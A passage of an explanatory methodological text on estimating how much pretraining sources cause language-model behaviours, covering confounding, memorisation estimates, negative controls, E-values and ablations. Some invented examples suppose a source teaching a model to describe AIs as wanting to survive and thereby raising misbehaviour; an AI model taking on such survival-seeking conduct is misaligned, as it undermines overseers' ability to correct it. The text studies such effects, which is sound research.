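The sign of the association therefore depended on the measure of exposure, even with the same model and corpus. For MMLU questions, density had no detectable association with how well the model predicted the question, and only a slight one with how well it predicted the right answer. A researcher who tries several measures and reports the one with the clearest result could easily be misled.

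### Stereotypes

Most frequency studies concern facts, but *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* applies the approach to an undesirable behaviour. Its tests use pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as a statement that a country is full of "lazy" people and the same statement with "diligent". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher length-adjusted probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

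For each pair, the researchers measured how closely the training text links the group with each description. They used *pointwise mutual information*:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u)P(v))]

Here P(u) and P(v) are the frequencies of the two words, and P(u, v) is how often they occur within 40 words of each other. The measure is zero if they occur together as often as expected by chance, and it rises by one each time that rate doubles. Subtracting the value for "diligent" from the value for "lazy" shows which of the two is more strongly associated with a given word in the text.

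The model tended to prefer the stereotype more often where the training text leaned towards it, even after the researchers adjusted for word frequency and sentence length. This association was absent before training began, appeared consistently from about 2,000 steps onwards in two families of models, and largely persisted through later training, including post-training. This is reasonable evidence that models pick up stereotypes from patterns in the text. But the counts come from samples of the training text that the researchers did not divide by source, so they don't show how much of the bias came from any one source.

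### Adjusting for confounders

An association can be misleading because text that has some property usually differs in other ways too. For small artificial languages, *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) distinguishes selecting training sets that happen to have a property from imposing the property on the text. Selection also favours the languages most likely to produce the property, which imposing it avoids.

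Elazar and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of imposing a property without actually doing so. They studied BERT and related models, which fill in a missing word, as in "Barack Obama was born in ___". They tested three hypotheses about how such models choose an answer:

- *Exact match*: the model repeats a sentence that appeared word for word in the training text.
- *Pattern and object*: it picks the answer that most often appears with the phrase "was born in", whoever the person is.
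- *Subject and object*: it picks the place that most often appears in the same sentence as Obama, whatever the question is.

They began by drawing a *causal graph*, in which each point is a variable and each arrow means that one variable directly affects another. Facts about the world affect which names appear together and which sentences people write. Those sentences make up the training text, which shapes the model. The model and the wording of the prompt produce the answer. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, namely that one variable has no direct effect on another.

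The graph shows where confounding can arise. Take the exact-match hypothesis. A famous fact is more likely to appear in a particular sentence, and the model is more likely to get it right anyway because so many other sentences mention it. The number of times the two names occur together therefore affects both the exposure and the outcome. Causal researchers call this route a *backdoor path*, and the way to block it is to compare cases with the same value of the confounder. If X is the exposure, Y the outcome and Z the confounders, the formula is

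P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

The expression do(X) means that someone sets X rather than observing it. The formula averages the outcome's rate at each level of the confounder, weighting each rate by the proportion of all cases at that level. An ordinary comparison uses different weights for the exposed and unexposed cases, which causes the confounding.

In the earlier example of 1,000 test prompts, a fifth were on contentious subjects. Among the prompts the source covered, the model misbehaved on 15% of the uncontentious ones and 30% of the contentious ones. Among the rest, the rates were 10% and 20%. The formula gives a misbehaviour rate of 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 30% = 18% if the source covered every prompt and 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12% if it covered none. The average effect is therefore six percentage points, compared with an unadjusted difference of nine.

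### Which cases to compare

There are an enormous number of possible combinations of subject, object, relation and sentence pattern, and most are absurd. For example, we already know that BERT won't predict "mathematics" as Obama's birthplace. Elazar and colleagues therefore considered only answers of the right type, such as places for a birthplace, and matched each exposed case with an unexposed one that was as similar as possible.

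The exact-match test compared two wordings of the same fact. "Edmonton is the capital city of Alberta" appeared in the training text, but "Alberta, which has the capital city Edmonton" did not. The model gave Alberta for both, so this pair is evidence against an effect of exact match.

To test the subject-and-object hypothesis, the researchers compared the object that appears most often with a subject to the second most frequent one. The web browser Safari appeared in 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. If the model completes a sentence about Safari with "Apple", the exposed case (Apple) counts as a success and the unexposed case (Google) as a failure. The researchers also wrote 194 "anti-patterns", such as "Safari was sold to ___", where "Apple" is probably wrong but a model that ignored the wording would still answer with it.

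They adjusted for the number of sentences in which a pair appears, but only in five broad bands. Paris appears with France in 31,535 sentences and with Germany in 3,042, yet both counts fall in the top band. So the comparison can't fully separate the effect of being the most frequent companion from the effect of appearing together much more often.

The table gives their estimates as differences in percentage points. BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa are related designs, and the MultiBERTs are 25 BERT-base models trained with different random seeds.

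| Model | Exact match | Pattern and object | Subject and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| MultiBERTs, average | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| ALBERT, four sizes | 4.2 to 6.3 | 3.1 to 8.2 | 14.0 to 16.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

The estimates varied little between seeds, with standard deviations of about one point, but much more between model designs. The researchers trained their own RoBERTa model on the same text as BERT, yet it relied mainly on the pattern, whereas BERT relied on the subject. They suggest this is because BERT and ALBERT also learn to judge whether two sentences belong together and RoBERTa does not. Whatever the reason, an effect measured in one model may not apply to another trained on the same text.

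Averages also hid large differences between relations. In the MultiBERTs, the subject-and-object effect was 58 points for capital cities and only 2 for places of birth.

A model that always picked the most frequent companion would score 100 on the subject-and-object measure, and one that always gave the correct answer would score close to zero. Untrained models also scored close to zero on two of the hypotheses, but their scores ranged from −3.5 to 3.6 on the pattern-and-object hypothesis. The smallest ALBERT estimate, 3.1, falls within that range, so it could be due to chance.

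The main weakness of Elazar and colleagues' study is unobserved confounding, which they call "the Achilles heel of most non-experimental studies", including their own. Their formula works only if they measured every variable that affects both exposure and outcome, an assumption they describe as strong and untestable. They drew the causal graph themselves, revising it until they agreed, and left it to later work to test how much a missing confounder could change the results. The reruns by Nadkarni and colleagues support part of the conclusion, because removing the documents that mentioned both names lowered accuracy but left much of the learning intact.

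### The order of training as a natural experiment

Developers usually shuffle the corpus before training, so whether a passage comes early or late is random. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* uses this randomness to measure how well a model remembers its training text. Its method, *difference-in-differences*, compares how the model's predictions change on passages it has just trained on with how they change over the same period on passages it never trains on.

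Suppose a developer saves a copy of the model before and after training it on a batch. The invented figures below are average log-probabilities per token, where values closer to zero mean better predictions.

| Passages | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the batch | −2.50 | −2.36 | +0.14 |
| Never used for training | −2.53 | −2.47 | +0.06 |

The estimated effect is 0.14 − 0.06 = 0.08, so training on the batch made each of its tokens about 8% more probable. Looking only at the batch would give 0.14, which includes the model's general improvement. Comparing the two groups only after training would give 0.11, which is too high because the batch was slightly easier from the start.

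If the model trains on the batch at step *g* and the developer tests it at a later step *c*, the estimator is

[Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_{g−1}(g)] − [Ȳ_c(∞) − Ȳ_{g−1}(∞)]

where Ȳ is the average log-probability and ∞ marks the passages never used for training. It depends on two assumptions. *Parallel trends* means that, without training on the batch, the model's predictions of those passages would have changed by the same amount as its predictions of the unused ones. Shuffling makes this plausible. It could fail if the batch contained an unusual amount of computer code at a time when the model was improving quickly at code. *No anticipation* means that training on the batch has no effect before it happens. Copies of a passage in earlier batches would still spoil the "before" measurement, so the researchers used a corpus from which its makers had removed duplicates.

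They applied the method to the Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested the models on 14,300 training passages and 2,000 unused ones at 96 points in the first pass through the corpus. Training on a batch had a larger immediate effect when the learning rate was high. Part of the effect then faded, and the rest levelled off after about 25,000 more steps. Larger models memorised more and for longer, while the method detected no lasting memorisation in the smallest. By the end of the pass, the effect of many batches was too small to detect, and the most recent batches had the strongest effects. The pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model could be predicted from the 410-million-parameter model.

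These estimates describe the actual training run, so they suit investigations of a particular model. They conflict with earlier work on the same models, which found that a passage's position had no effect on memorization. The researchers think different measures and statistical methods explain the conflict.

### From memory to behaviour

This method measures the probability that the model assigns to the passages themselves. Training on a story about a deceitful computer makes that story more probable, but this doesn't show whether the model has become more deceitful. A habit learned from the story could also persist after the model has forgotten the wording.

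If a batch changes the model's general habits, the model's predictions also change on the unused passages, and the subtraction removes that part of the effect. This helps isolate memorization but makes the method unsuitable for measuring a broad tendency.

To study behaviour instead, a researcher could measure responses to test prompts at each saved copy of the model. Prompts whose relevant documents had just appeared would form the exposed group, and prompts whose documents came later would form the comparison. No change to the training would be necessary, but the estimate would need several more assumptions:

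- Documents affect only the prompts they are relevant to, so there is no interference.
- Without the documents, the rate of misbehaviour would have changed equally on both sets of prompts.
- The effect lasts until the end of training and survives post-training.
- The effects of separate batches add up to the effect of the whole source.

Comparisons between more-exposed and less-exposed periods of training are most plausible for narrow behaviours, such as repeating a false claim that appears on a few web pages. They fail for a large source because shuffling spreads it almost evenly through training. The Pythia researchers grouped their batches into blocks of about a million sequences. If a forum supplied 1% of the sequences, its share of a block would nearly always fall between 0.98% and 1.02%. Every block would contain practically the same amount of forum text, leaving no less-exposed period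 for comparison.

Developers sometimes add a source at a known point in training, as in midtraining. But they often lower the learning rate and change other parts of the mixture at the same time, so comparing the model before and after would not isolate the source's effect.

### Cut-offs and release dates

A related design, *regression discontinuity*, compares cases just above and just below an arbitrary cut-off. If doctors prescribe a drug to everyone whose blood pressure exceeds a certain level, patients just above and just below that level should be much alike except for the drug. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. A common kind of tokeniser adds strings of letters to its vocabulary one at a time, in order of usefulness, and stops at a fixed number such as 32,000.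 The strings just inside and just outside the cut-off are similar, but the model processes each string inside it as one token and each string outside it as several.

In a 57-million-parameter model, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings inside the cut-off and −10.60 for those outside. Being in the vocabulary therefore made a string roughly 17 times as probable. In an 850-million-parameter model, the factor was about 2.7. The estimate is valid only if nothing else changes abruptly at the cut-off, and it applies only to strings near the cut-off. Lesci and colleagues had to train their own models because developers seldom publish the ranking of the strings that just missed the vocabulary.

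That study measured the effect of having a place in the vocabulary, but the same design could be used to study the effect of training on a document, because developers often score web pages for quality and keep only those above a threshold. Comparing pages just above and just below the threshold would show how training on a borderline page affects the model's predictions of that page. Like difference-in-differences, this would measure memory. To study behaviour, a researcher would need prompts that each depend on a single borderline page, such as questions about obscure facts. Borderline pages may also be quite unlike the typical page from a given forum.

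Su and colleagues came closer to studying behaviour when they checked whether test questions had leaked into training data. They used eight models of the same design, each trained on web pages collected in a different year from 2017 to 2024. The tests came out between 2018 and 2021. If people had copied the questions onto the web, models trained on pages collected after a test's release should have done better on that test, relative to tests not yet released. The researchers found no such improvement, and the correct answers were slightly less probable after release.

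The web changes in many ways every year, so comparing a 2019 model with a 2021 model would mix the effect of leaked questions with the effects of everything else that changed. Because the tests came out at different times, the researchers could compare tests that were already out in a given year with tests that were not, and subtract the changes common to both. The same method could be used with yearly models to study stories about AI, but only if the stories reached different subjects at different times and affected only the prompts on those subjects.

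### What a share requires

Converting an adjusted effect into a share also requires knowing how often the behaviour occurs. Elazar and colleagues take the 18.5-point effect to mean that 18.5% of BERT-base's predictions depend on the term that most often appears with the subject. But the same difference would arise if the rates with and without the exposure were 20% and 1.5%, or 60% and 41.5%. Among exposed examples, the exposure would account for 93% of the occurrences of the behaviour in the first case and 31% in the second.

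The backdoor formula can estimate the missing rate. In the example of 1,000 prompts, the model misbehaved on 15%, and the formula estimated that it would misbehave on 12% if the source covered none of them. The share is therefore (15 − 12)/15, or 20%, the same as Miettinen's formula gave. Multiplying the average effect of six points by the 45% of prompts that the source covers underestimates the share, giving 2.7 points, or 18%. This is because the source covers a larger fraction of the contentious prompts than of the others, and its effect on them is larger.

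The calculation requires uncovered prompts of every kind, because it uses them to estimate what would have happened on the covered prompts had they not been covered. If the source covers every contentious subject, there are no uncovered contentious prompts to compare against. A statistical model can fill the gap, but the answer then depends on that model's assumptions.

Corpus counts are also harder to interpret when the same material appears in several sources. Suppose two words occur together 1,000 times, 300 of them on one forum. Removing the forum would leave 700, so the researcher needs to compare the model's behaviour at counts of 1,000 and 700, not 1,000 and zero. If the model misbehaves 40% of the time and the rate rises by five percentage points with each doubling of the count, removing the forum would lower the rate by about 2.6 points. The forum would account for about 6% of the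 behaviour, although it supplied 30% of the co-occurrences.

If a behaviour appeared only above a threshold of 1,000 co-occurrences, removing 30% of them would eliminate it when the count was 1,200 but make no difference when it was 5,000. Estimating how the behaviour depends on the count therefore requires data on many word pairs with different counts, adjusted for confounders. If the question is about an assistant, the behaviour must be measured after post-training.

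Removing a source changes many counts at once, so its effect is hard to predict even with a good curve. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* compares billion-parameter models trained on an open corpus with and without particular sources. Removing text from the discussion site Reddit brought the gender bias scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Chance may explain some of this, because there was only one model per version of the corpus. Reddit may also contain some associations that strengthen a stereotype and others that weaken it. To predict the result from counts, a researcher would have to subtract Reddit's count for every word pair in the test and allow for the text that replaced Reddit.

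## Checking an observational estimate for confounding and other bias

Estimating an effect from corpus counts requires assuming that no unmeasured factor explains the association. Researchers cannot prove this from the counts alone, but they can look for signs that it is false and calculate how much the estimate would change if it were.

### A correlation that pointed the wrong way

In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues tested how badly such associations can mislead. They trained small models on artificial languages in which they could set how often an event occurred. Each language comes from an *automaton*, which moves between numbered states with fixed probabilities and writes a letter at each move.

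One automaton generates either a string of a's or a string that starts with b and contains an odd number of b's. Transformers easily learn the strings of a's but struggle to learn that the number of b's must be odd. Making the odd-b strings more probable gives the model more examples of them but also changes the average string length. If a model trained on few of these strings does badly, the cause could be the shortage of examples, the change in length or the difficulty of the task.

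The researchers compared two ways of relating a count to a model's error. *Conditioning* means drawing a corpus from each of many automata, training a model on each corpus, and grouping the results by how often the event happened to occur. *Intervening* means making every automaton produce a corpus with the chosen count. The two methods estimate

E[M | D ∈ P] and E[M | do(D ∈ P)]

where M is the model's error, D is the training corpus and P is the set of corpora with that count. Under conditioning, automata that naturally produce the count supply most of the corpora, and they may be unusually easy or hard to learn. Under intervention, the mix of automata stays the same at every count.

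To intervene on how often the event occurs, the researchers calculated, for each state, the probability that the rest of the string would contain the event zero times, once, twice and so on. Their program divides the chosen total number of occurrences among the strings in a corpus. It then builds each string letter by letter, with probabilities that depend on how many more occurrences the string must still contain.

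They tried this in three settings, with transformers and an older design called an LSTM:

- With the automaton described above and 200 random sets of probabilities, the two methods gave clearly different curves.
- With 952 random automata of 50 states each, the curves ran in opposite directions at low counts. Under intervention, error fell as the count rose. Under conditioning, it rose until the event occurred about 250 times and only then fell.
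- With one random automaton of 40 states and 400 sets of probabilities, the methods disagreed for most of the eight states shown. For three of these, the errors at low counts differed by a factor of about ten or more.

The reversal arose because few of the random automata produced the event rarely, and those few were easier to learn. Someone with only the correlations would have concluded that extra examples made learning harder. The models were small and the events exactly countable, so the experiment can't show how large such errors are in natural language. But counts in natural text can be confounded in many more ways.

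### Common causes

The usual source of error is a common cause, such as the topic or quality of the text. Suppose a model repeats false medical claims most often on subjects that a certain forum discusses. Subjects that attract cranks probably attract them everywhere, so other websites may make just as many false claims about those subjects. The forum would then appear to be the source even if the model had learned the claims elsewhere.

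An estimate that shrinks whenever the researcher adjusts for another rough measure of topic or quality may still be too high, since a better measure might shrink it further. Rough measures can leave most of the bias in place. In the earlier example of 1,000 test prompts, the source's share was 27% without adjustment and 20% after adjusting for whether each subject was contentious. If a classifier had labelled 20% of the prompts wrongly at random, the adjusted share would have been 26%, so the adjustment would have removed only about a sixth of the bias. Even with 5% of the labels wrong, the share would have been 23%.

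The remedy is to label the confounder carefully, by hand if necessary, and to compare prompts on the same narrow subject. A researcher who must use a classifier should check a sample of its labels and report its error rate.

### Adjusting for something the source changed

Adjustment can also remove a real effect. If smoking damages the lungs and the damage leads to cancer, comparing smokers and nonsmokers with equally damaged lungs would hide much of the harm from smoking. Epidemiologists call this *over-adjustment*.

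Suppose a source teaches a model to describe AIs as wanting to survive. The model does so on 60% of the prompts the source covers and 20% of the others. When it describes AIs this way, it then misbehaves 30% of the time, compared with 10% otherwise. It therefore misbehaves on 22% of the covered prompts and 14% of the others, so the source accounts for 36% of the misbehaviour on covered prompts. But a researcher who adjusted for how the model describes AIs would find no effect, because the source affects misbehaviour only through those descriptions.

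If the estimate falls sharply after adjusting for something measured in the trained model, such as its tone or its score on another test, the adjustment may have removed part of the source's effect. A researcher can avoid most such mistakes by listing the variables in the order in which their values became fixed. Adjusting for the subject of a prompt is safe in this respect because the subject doesn't depend on the source, but adjusting for the model's answer to another question may not be, since that answer may well depend on the source.

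Whether to adjust for a variable also depends on the effect being estimated. To estimate the effect of one exact sentence, Elazar and colleagues had to adjust for how often the two names occur together. Someone studying the total effect of the names occurring together should not adjust for the sentence, because part of that effect may come through it.

### Choosing prompts because the behaviour appeared

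People often start investigating a model because of a collection of bad answers, but the failures alone don't show how many of them a source caused. In the example of 1,000 prompts, the source covered 45% of all the prompts, so it would cover many of the 150 failures even if it had no effect. The fact that it covered 90 of them therefore doesn't mean that it caused 60% of the failures.

Choosing some prompts because the source covers them and others because the model failed on them can be worse. Suppose an auditor combines all the prompts the source covers with all the reported failures. The set then has 450 covered prompts, on which the model misbehaved 20% of the time, and 60 uncovered ones, on which it misbehaved every time. The source now appears to prevent four-fifths of the misbehaviour, but the uncovered prompts were included only because the model had failed on them.

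A failure rate close to 100% in any group is a sign of this error. So is a failure rate that drops when someone runs the same prompts again, because some of the original failures happened by chance.

A researcher with a file of failures can fix this without testing the model on thousands of new prompts. They need only take a random sample of the prompts that users send and find out which of them the source covers. Epidemiologists often do something similar when they compare people who have a disease with a random sample of the population the cases came from. Here, there are 90 covered failures for every 60 uncovered ones, a ratio of 1.5. Among all the prompts, the ratio is 450 to 550, or 0.82. Dividing 1.5 by 0.82 gives 1.83, the same crude relative risk that testing every prompt would give. Doing the calculation separately for contentious and uncontentious subjects gives the adjusted relative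 risk of 1.5.

### Comparing models from different developers

W. S. Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* showed that a correlation across groups can be very different from the correlation across their individual members. In American census data, the correlation between being born in the United States and being able to read was 0.118 across individuals, but the correlation between the state percentages was −0.526. Immigrants were slightly less likely to be able to read, but they tended to settle in states where literacy was high.

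The *ecological fallacy* is inferring an individual-level relationship from a group-level one. According to a passage quoted in Gelman's *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011), the name comes from Selvin in 1958 and the idea from the psychologist E. L. Thorndike in 1939. The passage adds that correlations between groups tend to be much higher than correlations between individuals, so a strong group-level correlation is not very impressive.

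For language models, the indivisible unit is the training run, and developers are the groups. Suppose that three developers have each trained two models, with these invented results:

| Developer | Forum text in first model | Misbehaviour | Forum text in second model | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 30% | 1.5% | 34% |
| B | 2.5% | 20% | 3.5% | 24% |
| C | 4.5% | 10% | 5.5% | 14% |

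Within each developer's pair of models, one more percentage point of forum text raises misbehaviour by four points. But when the developers' averages are compared, each extra percentage point of forum text goes with a five-point fall in misbehaviour. This could happen if the developers who use the most forum text also do the most post-training.

If an association changes size or direction when one compares only models from the same developer, differences between developers may be confounding it. The best remedy is to compare only models that share a design and post-training. If each developer has published just one model, no statistical adjustment can reliably separate the effect of the data from the effects of everything else the developer does differently. Adding more models from the same developers would not help much if each developer trained all its models on one corpus.

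### Negative controls

Laboratory scientists often repeat an experiment without its active ingredient. If they still get the result, something else must be producing it. Lipsitch and colleagues popularised the same idea in epidemiology in 2010 as *negative controls*. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a valid negative control. First, the exposure must not be able to cause a negative-control outcome, and a negative-control exposure must not be able to cause the outcome. Second, the control must share the confounders of the association under study.

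To use one for a pretraining source, a researcher can adapt their procedure:

1. Write down the confounders that might explain the association.
2. Find a behaviour or source that has the same confounders but can't have a causal effect.
3. Decide in advance what counts as no association, for example a relative risk between 0.9 and 1.1.
4. Repeat the original analysis with the control and change nothing else.

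Interference between prompts makes it hard to find a behaviour that a source can't affect to use as a control. A safer control is the same behaviour in a model that never trained on the source. If that model also misbehaves more on the prompts the source covers, the subjects of those prompts must be part of the reason.

In the example of 1,000 prompts, a model trained without the source but otherwise identical would misbehave on 13.3% of the covered prompts and 10.9% of the others. Its relative risk would be 1.22, whereas it would be 1 without confounding. Dividing the crude relative risk of 1.83 by 1.22 gives the correct answer, 1.5, and nobody has to measure contentiousness. A real control model would differ in other ways too, so the correction would be rougher.

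Text published after training ended can serve as a negative-control exposure, because the model can't have learned from it. If the model misbehaves more on subjects that a forum took up only later, something about those subjects must explain it. The prompts compared need equal coverage before the cut-off, because otherwise the later coverage may reflect earlier posts that did affect the model.

With many negative controls, a researcher can estimate how far off the method tends to be. Schuemie and colleagues developed this approach for drug safety and used 37 controls in one application and 67 in another. They fit a normal distribution to the controls' estimates and test the estimate of interest against that distribution instead of against zero.

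Suppose that fifty sources that cannot affect the behaviour have log relative risks that average 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15 after allowing for sampling error. The relative risk of 1.83 in the example has a logarithm of 0.61, with a standard error of 0.154 if the prompts are independent. An ordinary test divides 0.61 by 0.154, giving a P-value of about 0.0001. The calibrated test divides 0.61 − 0.20 by √(0.15² + 0.154²), or 0.215, giving a P-value of about 0.06, which is only suggestive evidence of a real association.

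A negative control can also mislead. *Negative controls*, a review of the concept's limits, points out that a control may show an association because of measurement error or missing data rather than confounding, and that two opposite biases may cancel and give a reassuring null result. Bots and colleagues add that a control rarely shares every confounder with the association under study. They recommend deciding in advance how close the match must be.

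### Dose-response

If a source causes a behaviour, one might expect more of the source to produce more of the behaviour. Bradford Hill included such a gradient among the considerations that favour a causal explanation. It rules out some alternatives, because a confounder can produce a gradient only if it becomes more common at each higher level of exposure.

Many confounders produce a dose-response relationship without any causal effect. Suppose that a model misbehaves on 10% of prompts about uncontentious subjects and 20% of prompts about contentious ones, and that a forum in its pretraining data has no effect on these rates. If contentious subjects make up 10% of the prompts on subjects the forum ignores, 40% on those it covers lightly and 70% on those it covers heavily, the model will misbehave on 11%, 14% and 17% of the prompts in these groups. The researcher should therefore look for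 the gradient separately within contentious and uncontentious subjects. In this example, neither would show one.

A true cause may also show no gradient. The corpora in a study may all contain so much of the source that adding more makes little difference, as may have happened with Tice and colleagues' documents about misbehaving AIs. An effect may need a minimum amount of text, so that counts of 10 and 100 have the same effect but a count of 1,000 would not. The direction of the effect can also change as the amount increases, as it did with the forum text that Li and colleagues studied. If text late in training matters most, the total amount is a poor measure of the dose.

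A flat dose-response curve is weak evidence that a source has no effect, unless the study includes models or prompts with practically none of that source. The most convincing curve comes from an experiment in which the researcher sets the amount of the source. For example, a researcher could train proxy models with none of it, half the usual amount, the usual amount and twice that, using several seeds for each. Topic can't confound this comparison, because the researcher decides how much of the source each model is trained on.

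### E-values

Some confounders are too weak to explain an observed association. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues argued in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959) that the excess risk among smokers was too great to come from an indirect association with some other cause. VanderWeele and Ding summarised this kind of argument with a single number in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (2017).

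Let RR_UD be the largest ratio by which an unmeasured confounder could raise the risk of the outcome. Let RR_EU be the largest ratio between how common any level of the confounder is among exposed units and among unexposed ones. Confounding can then inflate a relative risk by at most

B = RR_UD × RR_EU / (RR_UD + RR_EU − 1)

The *E-value* is the strength the confounder would need if both associations were equally strong. Writing E for both ratios and setting B equal to the observed relative risk RR gives E² − 2RR·E + RR = 0, so

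E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

For the crude relative risk of 1.83, the E-value is about 3.1. A confounder could explain the whole association if it were associated with both the source's coverage and the misbehaviour by that factor. If one of these associations were weaker than 3.1, the other would have to be stronger. VanderWeele and Ding also recommend calculating the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. Here the interval is about 1.36 to 2.48, and the E-value for its lower end is 2.05.

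For the British doctors' relative risk of 13.7, the E-value is 27. B can also never exceed RR_EU, however strongly the confounder affects the outcome. Fisher's hypothetical genes would therefore have to be at least 13.7 times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers to explain the whole association.

Corpus studies often report odds ratios, which exaggerate relative risks when the outcome is common. If the outcome occurs in at least 15% of cases, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio before using the formula. For Tice and colleagues' two main models, the odds ratio is 1.81, its square root is 1.34, and the actual relative risk is 1.45.

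A small P-value doesn't imply a large E-value. VanderWeele and Ding cite an analysis in which breastfeeding was associated with a 20% lower risk of childhood leukaemia, with a P-value below 0.001 but an E-value of only 1.8. The distinction is especially useful in corpus studies, which can have so many observations that even trivial associations have tiny P-values.

### Objections to the E-value

The main objection to the E-value is that it is just the relative risk in another form, so it contains no information about which confounders exist or how common they are. Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019) warn in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* that computing it automatically may become an excuse not to think seriously about confounding.

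*Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) reviewed 516 E-values from 87 papers. The median was 1.82 where researchers thought confounding was unlikely to affect their results and 1.88 where they thought it was likely, so the size of the E-value seems to have had little effect on what they concluded.

Critics have also disagreed about which way E-values mislead. Some worry that dozens of weak confounders could combine into a strong one, so a high E-value is wrongly reassuring. Others reply that adjusting for a few major confounders usually removes most of the bias, so a low E-value is needlessly alarming. Sjölander and Greenland (2022) show in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* that both can be right. They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study certain painkillers and later psychiatric diagnoses, and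 assumed that 14 measured characteristics were the only confounders so that they could leave some out and see the effect.

The relative risk was 1.24 without adjustment and 1.15 with full adjustment, so confounding had inflated it only slightly. The E-value was 1.79. Yet the 14 confounders together had associations of at least 9.9 with taking the painkillers and 261 with the diagnosis, far above the E-value. Putting those figures into the formula for B gave a lower bound of 0.13 for the true relative risk, too low to be useful. The associations were so large because they came from comparing the most extreme combinations of characteristics, which hardly any patients had.

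The example of 1,000 prompts shows a milder version. Contentious subjects double the rate of misbehaviour and are 3.67 times as common among covered prompts as among the others. B is therefore 1.57, and dividing 1.83 by it gives a lower bound of 1.17 for a true relative risk of 1.5. Knowing how common the confounder is gives a much better answer. If it multiplies the risk by γ and occurs in a proportion *p*₁ of the exposed units and *p*₀ of the unexposed ones, the confounding is

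[1 + *p*₁(γ − 1)] / [1 + *p*₀(γ − 1)]

With γ = 2, *p*₁ = 1/3 and *p*₀ = 1/11, this is 1.22, the same as the negative control gave. The formula assumes that the confounder has the same proportional effect with and without the exposure, as it does here.

VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, ask researchers to name possible confounders and compare the E-value with the associations of the confounders they measured. This is sensible advice for corpus studies, where imbalances can be very large. A forum about AI safety may cover prompts about shutdown fifty times as often as prompts about cooking, so an E-value of 3 would offer little reassurance if topic were unmeasured. Sjölander and Greenland still consider the E-value useful for a quick check on one known confounder. The E-value does not account for bias from badly chosen prompts,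 over-adjustment or a filter that misses part of the source.

### Triangulation

Repeating a biased method reproduces the bias. Epidemiologists therefore check whether methods with different likely biases agree, which they call *triangulation*. For example, Fisher objected that the same genes might lead people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. The rise of lung cancer in whole populations strengthened the case against smoking because genes could not easily explain it.

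Suppose each method for estimating a source's share has its own bias, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points across methods, and each estimate also has a random error of 3 points. Averaging four estimates from one method leaves a typical error of √(6² + 3²/4), or 6.2 points. Averaging one estimate from each of four methods with unrelated biases leaves √((6² + 3²)/4), or 3.4 points.

Comparing several methods helps only if their biases are unrelated. Corpus statistics, influence scores and proxy models would all inherit the same mistake if they used one keyword list to identify the source. They would also share any problem with the test, such as a model that guesses. A researcher should therefore vary the way of identifying the source and the set of prompts, as well as the estimation method.

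Using methods with opposite biases is especially useful. A corpus comparison that leaves out a confounder often overestimates the share, while an ablation with a leaky filter tends to underestimate it. If the first gives 25% and the second 18%, the truth probably lies between them. Two corpus comparisons that both gave 25% would be less informative, because both could be overestimates.

### When a correlation and an ablation disagree

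Suppose a developer has the same 1,000 prompts and 150 failures, and the suspected source is a forum. After adjusting for contentiousness, the corpus comparison puts the forum's share of the failures at 20%. The developer then trains five models with the forum and five with other text in its place, keeping everything else the same. The average failure rate is 15% with the forum and 14% without it, so the forum's share is only about 7%.

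The first step is to rule out chance. If the rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the 95% interval for the ablation's share is about −2% to 15%, which excludes 20%. With one model on each side, the interval would have been −12% to 25%, which includes 20%, so there would have been no clear disagreement to explain.

The developer should next check the filter. If the behaviour changes in proportion to exposure, a true share of 20% would appear as 7% only if the filter had missed about two-thirds of the forum. Reading a sample of the documents the filter let through would probably reveal a failure that large.

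The models trained without the forum provide the most useful check. Suppose they misbehave on 18% of the prompts the forum covered and 10.7% of the others, compared with 20% and 10.9% for the models trained with it. Removing the forum then lowers the relative risk only from 1.83 to 1.68. Most of the association remains without the forum, so the forum can't be responsible for most of it.

The developer should therefore rely on the ablation to estimate the effect of removing the forum. The corpus comparison may have missed a confounder, or text from other websites may produce the same behaviour on the same subjects. Retraining without any text on those subjects would help to distinguish these explanations. If misbehaviour on those subjects then fell sharply, such text would be contributing to it, even though the forum adds little to what other sites supply.

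An ablation isn't always this trustworthy. If the developer had used small proxy models that rarely misbehaved, or had removed the forum only from a short stretch late in training, a share of 7% could reflect the experiment's design more than the forum's influence. The corpus comparison would at least concern the full model, and the developer would need a better ablation before choosing between 7% and 20%.

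## Dividing the share among several sources

Sources can repeat or reinforce one another, so their separate shares need not add up to 100% or to the share of all of them together. The sum of the separate shares can differ greatly from the combined share.

### Sources that repeat each other

Suppose forums A and B promote the same false health claims. A developer trains a model on each combination of the two and measures how often each model repeats the claims.

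| Text in the corpus | Rate of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Neither forum | 10% |
| Forum A only | 30% |
| Forum B only | 30% |
| Both forums | 32% |

The model people use was trained on both forums. Removing only forum A lowers its rate from 32% to 30%, so A's share is 2/32, or 6%, and B's share is the same. Removing both lowers the rate to 10%, so their joint share is 22/32, or 69%. A developer who tested the forums one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered much.

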